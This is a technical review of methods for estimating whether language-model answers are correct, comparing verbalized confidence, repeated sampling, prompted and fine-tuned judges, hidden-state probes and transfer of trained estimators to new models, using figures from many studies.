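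An ECE of 0.009 is about as low as can be expected on 1,953 answers, because chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated score an average ECE of about 0.009 or more. But a low ECE doesn't require informative scores, so the Brier score is a better guide here. Giving every answer the same confidence would result in a Brier score of about 0.25. Isotonic verbalized confidence improves on that by 0.02 and Pinocchio by 0.09, so Pinocchio is clearly more useful despite its higher ECE.

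Recalibrating Pinocchio as well would make the comparison fairer. Platt scaling on 100 graded answers from each target model lowered its average ECE from 0.103 to 0.064. The comparison would still be unequal, because the verbalized baselines were fitted on nearly 1,000 answers. If recalibration removed all of Pinocchio's calibration error, its Brier score would fall by at least the square of its original ECE, or about 0.01.

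Isotonic regression raised the AUROC of verbalized confidence from 0.610 to 0.644. It never reverses the order of two scores, but it can raise AUROC by creating ties. If answers with a stated confidence of 95 are right less often than answers with a stated confidence of 90, it gives both groups the same score, and a tie contributes more to AUROC than a wrong ordering.

### Which target models the comparison covers

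Pinocchio's training data includes answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3, but the comparison with verbalized confidence doesn't seem to cover them. Hayes and colleagues report it separately for only three target models and say they did not rerun the baselines for newer ones.

| AUROC | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, raw | 0.645 | 0.637 | 0.569 |
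| Verbalized confidence and answer length | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| Pinocchio | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.835 |

For the four stronger models, Pinocchio's AUROC is between 0.852 and 0.862, and it is compared only with answer length. It is unknown whether these models' stated confidence is as weak as GPT-5-mini's.

Other studies suggest that the reliability of a model's own confidence varies widely between models. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) measured the verbalized confidence of four commercial models on three sets of mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini's AUROC was 0.638, close to Hayes and colleagues' figure, and the others ranged from 0.557 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.686 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found Brier scores from 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Within each generation the larger model did better, but newer models were not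 always better than older ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a baseline measured on one model holds for its successor, or even for another size of the same model.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp et al., 2026) reports much better results for verbalized confidence in three open reasoning models. From a single reply, it had an average AUROC of 0.738 on science and engineering tasks and 0.746 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Pinocchio's AUROC on GPQA was only 0.653, so its overall lead of 0.25 over verbalized confidence may not hold on every kind of question. The comparison doesn't show that verbalized confidence is better, because the two GPQA figures come from different target models and Pinocchio's is based on 90 answers.

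Del and colleagues also tested a simple alternative that Hayes and colleagues left out, which needs no labels. They asked for two replies, averaged the stated confidences of those that gave the majority answer, and then averaged that figure with the share of replies that agreed. AUROC rose to 0.842 in mathematics, 0.802 in science and engineering, and 0.749 in the humanities. Asking for a second reply doubles the cost of every answer, which is considerable for a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. An operator who can afford that should test this method before paying for thousands of graded answers.

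### Repeated sampling and token probabilities

Hayes and colleagues first had a small open model answer each question five times, as a substitute for sampling the target model. The resulting AUROCs were about 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. This is weak evidence about sampling the target itself, since the questions on which one model's answers vary need not be the ones another model gets wrong.

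They then sampled open target models directly. For Llama 3.1 8B, they drew ten replies to each of 700 questions, 100 from each of seven difficult benchmarks. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476, and 0.477 with 40 replies instead of ten. LofreeCP, the best sampling method, reached 0.574, while Pinocchio reached 0.811 on the same answers. For two larger open models, the best sampling methods scored 0.588 and 0.553, and Pinocchio scored 0.806 and 0.836.

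The breakdown by benchmark for Llama is less one-sided. The middle column gives the highest AUROC of any sampling method, which slightly favors sampling because the best method differs from row to row.

| Benchmark | Correct answers out of 100 | Best sampling method | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 53 | 0.682 | 0.951 |
| ChemBench | 43 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| GPQA | 29 | 0.556 | 0.598 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.630 | 0.869 |
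| OmniMath | 6 | 0.876 | 0.783 |
| BBEH | 3 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
| SimpleQA | 2 | 0.827 | 0.791 |

Sampling does best on three benchmarks. On two of them, OmniMath (competition mathematics) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), the best method is SPUQ, which also varies the wording of the question. Hayes and colleagues suggest that short answers make disagreement between samples more informative. That is plausible, but Llama answered only eleven questions correctly across the three benchmarks, so the scores there are weak evidence about both sampling and Pinocchio.

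Among the four benchmarks with more correct answers, Pinocchio has a large lead on LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam and almost none on ChemBench and GPQA. Part of its overall lead over LofreeCP comes from pooling the benchmarks. When AUROC is computed on each benchmark separately and then averaged, Pinocchio scores 0.745 and LofreeCP 0.632, which reduces the lead from 0.237 to 0.113.

The same semantic entropy program worked better on easier questions with short answers, with AUROCs of 0.740 on TriviaQA, 0.679 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and 0.629 on Natural Questions. Hayes and colleagues don't report Pinocchio's results on these datasets, so they never compare the two where sampling is strongest and many answers are correct. SimpleQA allows a rough comparison. Mbacke and colleagues drew 20 extra replies from three GPT-4.1 models, and their best sampling scores had AUROCs of 0.725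 to 0.790. Pinocchio's was 0.773 on 120 answers from other models. Sampling may therefore rank answers to short factual questions about as well as a trained estimator, but it costs many times as much per answer.

Sampling can fail on hard questions because the model repeats the same mistake across samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* cites an experiment by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions on which more than 80% of its replies agreed. Hayes and colleagues identify a second cause in their own set-up. The model that grouped replies by meaning had been trained on pairs of short sentences, and when replies contained several paragraphs of reasoning, it often separated two correct solutions or merged two different wrong ones.

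This second problem is avoidable when each reply ends in a letter or number. Del and colleagues compared only the final answers, and agreement among eight replies had an AUROC of 0.754 on GPQA Diamond. Hayes and colleagues' semantic entropy scored 0.516 on GPQA with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap could come from comparing only final answers, but it could also come from the models, since Del and colleagues used much stronger reasoning models. Either way, the near-chance results don't show that sampling is useless on hard questions in general.

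*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three measures of GPT-4.1-mini's own confidence on the same 50 GPQA questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among replies, 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance. On competition mathematics problems, the model stated a readable confidence in only 3 of 50 cases.

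Token probability did even worse than sampling on the hard questions. Hayes and colleagues had full access to Llama's token probabilities and got an AUROC of 0.413 from the average log-probability of a reply. Ulmer and colleagues got 0.69 to 0.79, but on much shorter answers. In a long reply, most tokens belong to the explanation, so the average probably depends more on how predictable the prose is than on the conclusion. Hayes and colleagues list verbalized confidence beside these results at 0.610, but they may have copied that figure from their main comparison rather than measured it, since the two are identical and the main comparison did not include this Llama model.

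### The weak judge baseline

The most surprising result in Pinocchio's main comparison is how poorly the prompted judge performed. Hayes and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini each question and answer, without the reference answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.532, where chance is 0.5, and its Brier score was 0.257, slightly worse than a constant score would get.

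The judge's result looks more like the product of a faulty test than a fair measure of what a judge can do. GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.645 when it rated its own answers, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 0.687 and 0.821 as a judge of trivia answers. The judge's confidence interval, from 0.524 to 0.540, is about a third as wide as the combined baseline's, which suggests that many answers had the same score. The parser may have contributed, because it assigned 0.5 whenever it found neither a number nor a clear verdict in the judge's reply.

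The judge also read only the first 800 characters of each answer, roughly 130 words, although some answers were longer than 5,000 tokens. Hayes and colleagues chose this limit to match Pinocchio's input, but it affected the two differently. Pinocchio was trained on answers cut at the same length, so it could learn to use whatever signs appear early in a reply, and a longer limit barely helped it. A judge that tries to check the solution needs to see how it ends, and many of the cut answers probably didn't include a conclusion.

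Hayes and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options. With the same 800-character limit, Jev had an AUROC of 0.666 on 1,718 answers to text questions, compared with 0.868 for Pinocchio. The gap ranged from 0.046 on GPQA to 0.375 on LiveBench, a pattern similar to the one with sampling. LiveBench mixes several kinds of task, so Pinocchio may have learned which kinds the target models usually fail.

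A stronger judge baseline would use a current model that reads the whole answer and any image, and solves the problem itself before giving a probability. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the verdicts of recent GPT, Claude and Gemini judges were more consistent with their stated confidence than those of earlier generations. Those judges decided whether a text was faithful to its source article, which is easier than checking an answer to an expert question. Until someone runs this stronger judge on Pinocchio's test set, the figure of 0.532 is poor evidence that training beats prompting. The Qwen3-8B comparison on TriviaQA is better evidence because it holds the underlying model fixed.

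### Using the model's own confidence as an input

A trained estimator can take the target model's own confidence as an input, so a developer can use both. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) did this by sampling several replies, measuring how similar each was to the others, and training a classifier to predict correctness from those similarities. *Assessing Confidence in Large Language Models by Classifying Task Correctness* reports that such classifiers were generally better calibrated and more predictive than the closest baselines on six datasets, with only a small labelled set.

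Mbacke and colleagues used logistic regression and random forest classifiers (a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees) to combine existing confidence scores with the target model's grades on similar questions. The similar questions were each question's 20 nearest neighbours in a reference set kept separate from the training data.

The tests used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano with two multiple-choice datasets, CommonsenseQA and SciQ, and two sets of short factual questions. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. The sampling column uses the best of several scores for each model.

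| Dataset | Verbalized confidence | Sampling scores | Verbalized confidence and neighbours | All of these together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.689 | 0.662 | 0.699 | 0.740 |
| SciQ | 0.834 | 0.691 | 0.843 | 0.876 |
| Natural Questions | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.736 | 0.775 |
| SimpleQA | 0.639 | 0.761 | 0.659 | 0.774 |

The full combination of sampling scores, verbalized confidence and neighbours had the best AUROC for all but one pair of model and dataset, but it needs 20 extra replies per question. The single-reply version gained only 0.01 to 0.02 over verbalized confidence, and on SimpleQA it scored about 0.10 below sampling alone. Knowing how the model did on similar questions therefore helps only a little by itself. Mbacke and colleagues didn't test sampling scores and verbalized confidence together without the neighbours, so it isn't clear how much the neighbours contribute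 to the full combination.

Verbalized confidence was again easy to recalibrate. With GPT-4.1 on Natural Questions, fitting a single parameter lowered its ECE from 0.322 to 0.016, below the full combination's 0.029. This fit had a lower ECE than the full combination on five of the twelve model-dataset pairs and tied on one. It did much worse on SimpleQA with GPT-4.1, where its ECE was 0.183 and the full combination's was 0.040.

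Mbacke and colleagues also ran APRICOT with its default settings and measured AUROCs between 0.412 and 0.543, whereas Ulmer and colleagues had reported at least 0.72 after tuning the settings for each dataset. On SciQ with GPT-4.1, the rerun had an ECE of 0.966, which means it gave scores near zero to answers that were nearly all correct, so the training had evidently failed. Mbacke and colleagues reasonably argue that their own method has the advantage of not needing such tuning. But an untuned estimator is as poor a baseline as uncalibrated verbalized confidence, so the result doesn't show how a properly trained APRICOT would compare.

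The method needs a new classifier for each dataset and a reference set large enough to contain close neighbours. Mbacke and colleagues used between 4,326 and 10,000 questions per dataset, so the method reduces computation more than it reduces grading. They did not compare it with a fine-tuned language model such as Pinocchio.

XConf, the method in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, finds the 50 graded past tasks closest to the current one in both content and the model's stated confidence, then calculates the share the model got right. If the model usually states 0.9 confidence on a certain kind of task but succeeds on 60% of them, this step returns about 0.6. The model then reads some of that record, including notes it wrote about past mistakes, and states its confidence again. XConf averages this new confidence with the share from the first step.

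With one answer per task, XConf matched or beat the AUROC of agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, and its ECE was much lower. Agreement did not use the graded record, so part of that difference comes from the labels. Unlike Pinocchio, XConf must query the target model again after each answer, but it can use newly graded answers immediately, without retraining.

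## Choosing between the target model and an outside model as judge

The developer of an estimator has to choose which existing model to build it from. If a language model has private information about its own correctness that others can't get from the question and answer, the target model itself might be the best judge. A customer without access to its weights would then lose information that grading more answers can't replace. If there is no such information, a customer with only black-box access loses little. When GPT-4 answered "Presley", its internal states may have marked the name as a guess. An outside model can't see those states, but it may know about Elvis Perkins.

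### Borrowing another model's confidence

In November 2023, neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 returned token probabilities. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tried a substitute that needed no training. They gave Llama 2 70B the same multiple-choice questions and used the probability it assigned to its own choice as the confidence in GPT-4's answer. They did not include GPT-4's answer in Llama's input, and the two models could have chosen different options.

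Their main measure was selective accuracy, the accuracy on the most confident share of answers, averaged over all possible shares. Random confidence would score 73.5%, GPT-4's plain accuracy. These are the averages over 12 datasets:

| Confidence in GPT-4's answers | Selective accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Weighted average of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 |
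| GPT-4's stated confidence, from five samples | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Five samples and Llama 2's probability | 84.6% | 0.741 |

Llama's probability had higher selective accuracy than GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of the 12 datasets, although its average AUROC was hardly better. Combining the two worked well because GPT-4's stated confidences were often tied. GPT-4 stated 0.9 on half the questions and used only eight different values in all. Giving Llama's probability a weight of 0.1%, just enough to break the ties, raised AUROC to 0.692.

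Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation is that questions that were hard for Llama tended to be hard for GPT-4 too. But Llama's probability doesn't reveal GPT-4's error when both models are confident of the same wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, Llama's probability had an AUROC below 0.55, while GPT-4's stated confidence had 0.665.

Stated confidence can poorly reflect the information a model has, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked private information. On Llama 2's own answers, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, while its token probabilities had 0.738. Training the target model and the outside model to judge the same answers is a fairer test.

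### Training models to judge each other

A model that predicts its own correctness well may still be using only information available to an outside model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own hidden states. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the reports didn't require access to those states. Testing whether a model uses private information about itself therefore means comparing it with an outside model.

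Xiao, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. A judge that starts from the target's weights processes the question much as the target did, so it can learn to use any information in its internal states about whether the answer is correct.

| Judge | Target model | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
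| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

With the answer visible, Qwen was far better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. Xiao, Patil and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. They then removed the answers so that knowing the right one would help less, and concluded that the two judges were about equally good for either target.

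That conclusion rests on accuracy, which isn't enough to decide the question here. When the two judges weren't given answers, their predictions about Qwen were correct 83.1% and 82.8% of the time, no better than always predicting success. Qwen's AUROC was 0.031 higher than Llama's when Qwen was the target, and the two were nearly equal when Llama was the target.

The crossed design allows a cleaner calculation. Take the average AUROC of the two models judging themselves, and subtract their average when judging each other. Each model appears once as judge and once as target in both averages, so differences in general strength should roughly cancel. The same calculation works for the smaller pairs that Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained:

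| Pair of models | Answer shown | Judging themselves | Judging each other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3 70B | No | 0.755 | 0.743 | +0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | No | 0.729 | 0.720 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | No | 0.738 | 0.733 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3 70B | Yes | 0.813 | 0.830 | −0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 0.783 | 0.797 | −0.014 |

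Models seem to have a slight advantage in judging themselves from the question alone, and a slight disadvantage once the answer is visible. These differences are close to the noise, since Qwen2.5-7B's question-only AUROC on itself was 0.719 in one comparison and 0.730 in another, apparently with the same set-up.

Fine-tuning could in principle have damaged a model's access to its own states, so Xiao, Patil and colleagues also had five untrained models judge themselves and one another:

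| Judge | AUROC on its own answers | Average AUROC on the other four models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.717 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.794 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.587 | 0.685 |

Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models. Only Mistral was clearly better at judging its own answers than other models' answers, but every other model judged Mistral's answers better than Mistral did. In a separate test without training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.03 better on their own answers, so there is some evidence for using the target model as judge.

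Xiao, Patil and colleagues infer that a judge's strength matters more than self-knowledge. Their results support this well when the judge can see the answer. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues found something similar two years earlier in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to predict correctness, was better than LLaMA-2 7B at ranking LLaMA-2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct. They concluded that one strong model could estimate confidence for many others, including closed ones. Neither study shows that the target model lacks private information, because a stronger outside model could judge better even if the target had some.

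### Why models miss their own mistakes

A model that judges its own answer uses the same knowledge that produced it. If the clues in the guitarist question led GPT-4 to answer "Presley", they will probably lead it to the same name when it is asked whether "Presley" is correct.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) measured this effect with questions about medical images. Six open models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. A judge that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

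Hiding the answer didn't solve the problem. When a model reworked the question without seeing its earlier wrong answer, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error 79% of the time. So shared knowledge seems to be the main cause, more than the influence of seeing a proposed answer. But the comparison covers only wrong answers. If a judge is also more likely to accept its own correct answers, its ranking may suffer less than these odds suggest.

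*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tests prompted judges on nine benchmarks, using 37 models in all. It measures how much accuracy improves if a system keeps only the answers a judge accepts. Suppose the target model is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the judge also accepts 40% of the wrong answers, 77% of the accepted answers are correct, an improvement of 17 points. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers, the improvement is only six points.

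The improvement was smallest when models judged themselves and largest when the judge came from another model family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled the target's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models already check their work while answering, and found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's replies but only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's.

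The comparison of improvements is biased towards outside judges. A strong model has little to gain from judging itself, because a model that is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most ten points. The average across families includes weak target models, which have much more room to improve. This problem has less effect on the finding about similarity and wrong answers.

Neither study trained its judges on graded answers. Such training can teach a model to give low scores to the kinds of answer it would otherwise accept, which may be why the disadvantage in the trained comparisons was so small.

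### What agreement between models can hide

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide private information, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If Gemma's hidden states predict whether Gemma can recall a fact, they will usually also predict whether Llama can. Gemma could therefore predict Llama's success as well as Llama does, even if each model has private information.

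To look for such a signal, they gave each question to a model and recorded the model's hidden states at the last token, before any answer. They then trained a linear probe on these states to predict whether the target model would answer correctly. For each target, they compared a probe on its own states with the best probe on another model's states. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without its source documents), and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K).

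On the full test sets, only Gemma predicted the correctness of its own factual answers clearly better than the outside models did, by about 0.02 AUROC. Gemma's states were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' correctness, so they may just represent question difficulty well. In mathematics, no model had an advantage in predicting its own correctness.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining them, only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. Retraining on these questions could have taught an outside probe to reverse its own model's signal, because the two models' labels are exact opposites there. The probe on the target's own states now outperformed the outside probe in all nine combinations of target and factual dataset. In mathematics it still had no advantage.

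The factual advantage was absent in early layers, appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. This is consistent with the model gradually retrieving a stored fact. Difficulty in mathematics may depend more on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can assess. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3-32B, the pattern held on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but was weaker on Mintaka.

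They describe the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}$$

In the version with Qwen3-32B, most of the differences on factual questions were between 0.015 and 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The other factual results imply AUROCs between about 0.48 and 0.57 for probes on the target's own states. These are averages over all layers. The best single layers did somewhat better, but their implied AUROCs were still no higher than about 0.61. On these questions, even the target's own hidden states are weak predictors of whether it will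 be right.

### How far the reply reaches

Selecting questions on which the models disagree also makes the outside probe less accurate. Suppose Gemma's states indicate that it can correctly answer a question about Elvis Perkins. A probe trained on all questions will have learned that Llama can probably answer it too. But if Gemma is right on a disagreement question, Llama is wrong by definition, so the signal that helped on ordinary questions now misleads the probe. Part of the target model's measured advantage therefore comes from the outside probe's drop in accuracy.

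The result is still evidence of private information, because selecting for disagreement should hurt both probes equally if both models' states contained only the same public facts about the question. But the result is poor evidence of a practical benefit, because an operator can't identify the disagreement questions without grading the answers first. On unselected factual questions, probes on the other targets' own states scored between 0.014 worse and 0.002 better than probes on the best outsider's states.

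The probes also read only the question. In the question-only experiments by Xiao, Patil and colleagues, which are the closest comparison, models also had a slight advantage when judging themselves. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An estimator normally reads the answer as well, and Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether the private signal still adds anything when the answer is available.

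Research on a different kind of self-prediction shows why the choice of judge matters. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of replies they had not yet written, such as the second character. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, reached 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o reached 49.4% on its own replies and Llama reached 36.6% on GPT-4o's. More training data barely improved the outside model's accuracy.

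Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by partly working out its reply internally and then reading off the property being predicted. An estimator gains nothing from this ability, because it already has the reply. Correctness also depends on facts about the world, and the target model has no special access to those. Even when the task is to predict behaviour, an outside model sometimes does better than the target. GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?" slightly better than Llama did, at 76.5% against 74.5%.

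Ashuach and colleagues found the private signal in the hidden states, so their result is a reason to want a model's weights. It doesn't support choosing the target model as judge when the customer lacks those weights.

### Picking a base model

For an estimator that reads answers, the crossed experiments support using whichever model best answers the kind of questions users ask, among those the developer can afford to fine-tune and run. The similar results for Pinocchio's different sizes suggest that strength may matter less on questions too hard for any affordable model. A customer whose provider offers fine-tuning has little reason to pay for a version of the target model trained to judge the target's own answers.

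Studies of prompted judges support choosing a judge from a different family than the target when two candidates are equally strong. Family should only break ties, because a model's disadvantage in judging its own answers was under 0.02 after training, while Qwen's greater strength gave it an advantage of 0.087 on Llama's answers.

The main exception is for factual questions, when the estimator uses only the question. In that case, a probe on the target's hidden states is worth trying if the developer has the weights, but it will probably gain at most around 0.02 over a good outside model. For mathematics, the evidence gives no reason to prefer the target's hidden states.

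Developers with no graded answers can start by combining the target's stated confidence with an open model's probability, as Shrivastava and colleagues did. If the format allows it, they should use the probability that the open model gives to the target's answer, because the open model's confidence in its own answer doesn't indicate whether the two models agree.

A developer with about a thousand graded answers can fine-tune two candidate judges on them and compare their AUROCs on the same held-out questions. Kapoor and colleagues found that this many answers was enough for a fine-tuned model to outperform untrained methods. If the AUROCs differ by only about 0.01, the cheaper model is the better choice.

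## Moving the estimator to a new target model

Providers release new models every few months, and at first nobody has graded a new model's answers. A developer with an estimator for older models can apply it to the new one immediately, but it may no longer rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It may also rank them well but give probabilities that are far from the new model's accuracy.

The second problem can occur without the first. Suppose an estimator is calibrated on its source models, and the new model is simply right less often. Its correct answers get the same range of scores as the source models' correct answers, and so do its incorrect ones. AUROC therefore stays the same, but by Bayes' rule the probability $p$ that an answer with score $s$ is correct becomes

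$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{1-\pi_{\text{new}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the accuracies of the source models and the new model. The answers in Pinocchio's main test set were right 52% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B answered 21% of a set of hard questions correctly. With these accuracies, a score of 0.70 should be 0.36.

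### Measuring how much the replies vary

One way to make an estimator transferable is to give it inputs that mean the same thing for every target model. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024; journal version 2025), Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues measured how much a model's replies vary across different forms of the same prompt. They collected five replies to the original prompt and five to each variant, which they made by translating the prompt into French and back, reordering sentences that contain names, repeating one of those sentences, or removing common words such as "the". For each form, they counted the distinct meanings among the five replies and measured the replies' average word overlap. For longer replies, they also measured whether two parts of one reply contradict each other.

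A logistic regression on these few numbers predicts whether the target's answer is correct, which here means a ROUGE score above 0.3. They trained one on 1,000 questions for each combination of dataset and target model (GPT-4, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Flan-UL2), then applied it to the other three models on the same dataset. These are the average AUROCs:

| Dataset | Trained on the target itself | Trained on another model | Largest single loss |
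|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.898 | 0.881 | 0.04 |
| SQuAD | 0.845 | 0.829 | 0.06 |
| CoQA | 0.888 | 0.860 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions | 0.885 | 0.870 | 0.03 |

Moving the estimator to another model lowered the average score by about 0.02. When Pedapati and colleagues instead trained on fewer of the target's own answers, the average over the same 16 combinations was 0.851 with 250 answers and 0.863 with 500. An estimator trained on 1,000 graded answers from another model therefore performed about as well as one trained on 500 from the target itself.

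The method needs no graded answers from the new model, but it needs about 25 extra replies to every question. Sampling three replies per form instead of five would reduce that to 15 and lower AUROC by at most 0.03. The evidence covers only ranking, since the paper reports no ECE for the transferred estimators. Most answers were limited to about five words, and both the labels and half the features depend on word overlap, so the short answers may have raised all the AUROCs.

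### Reading text instead of hidden states

A classifier trained on one model's hidden states usually doesn't work on another's. In a pilot test for *CHORD* (2026), three such classifiers worked well on the model they were trained on but performed close to chance on two others, even though all three models had hidden states of the same size. The same position in the hidden state evidently represents different things in different models.

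This problem disappears if one fixed model processes the text from every target model. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, passed replies from six models through a separate observer model and trained a linear probe on the observer's hidden states to detect claims that the supplied documents don't support. Leaving one of the six models out of training lowered AUROC by about 0.02. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a similar drop of 0.02 to 0.04 when the model a probe was trained on processes text generated by another model.

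Probabilities transferred less well than rankings. About 35% of the replies in Rathmayr and colleagues' test set contained unsupported claims, and their best probe had an F1 of 0.76 at a threshold of 0.5. On the two models where about 10% of replies contained such claims, F1 at the same threshold was 0.40. F1 tends to fall when errors are rarer, but they also found that calibration worsened as the error rate moved further from the average.

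### Several source models instead of one

Xiao, Patil and colleagues compared their multi-model estimator, trained on eight models' answers to MMLU, with single-model estimators, each trained on the target's own answers. The multi-model estimator's training data did not include answers from the last two targets in the table.

| Target model | AUROC, single-model | AUROC, multi-model |
|---|---|---|
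| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.864 | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.848 | 0.878 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Phi-3-mini (unseen) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (unseen) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The multi-model estimator did better on all eight source models, averaging 0.866 against 0.825. It also did better on all eight on TriviaQA, averaging 0.901 against 0.869. The three largest gains on MMLU were for Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3 70B. These are strong models with few wrong answers to learn from, so their estimators probably benefit most from other models' mistakes.

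On models it had not been trained on, the multi-model estimator outperformed an estimator trained on nearly 10,000 of Phi-3-mini's own answers and matched one trained on Qwen3-32B's. Phi-3-mini is the harder test because the training data included several Qwen models but no other Phi model. The multi-model estimator also remained well calibrated on the new models. It probably helped that they were answering the same kind of exam question as the source models.

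Part of the advantage comes from more training. The multi-model estimator had eight times as many examples as each of the eight single-model estimators. When Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained both kinds until validation loss began to rise, the multi-model estimator's lead on Llama 3.1 8B shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. It still had eight graded answers to every question. The researchers didn't test a single-model estimator with eight times as many questions, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining lead comes from the variety of models.

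### Pinocchio on thirteen unseen models

Hayes and colleagues tested transfer more widely by applying Pinocchio, without the tag that names the target, to thirteen models from eight organisations. They also measured how well answer length alone predicted correctness.

| Target model | AUROC, Pinocchio | AUROC, length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.863 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.583 |
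| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.642 |
| Devstral-2-24B | 0.826 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.825 | not reported |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.585 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.807 | 0.669 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.804 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 0.802 | 0.515 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.801 | 0.645 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.793 | 0.623 |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 0.793 | 0.621 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.671 |

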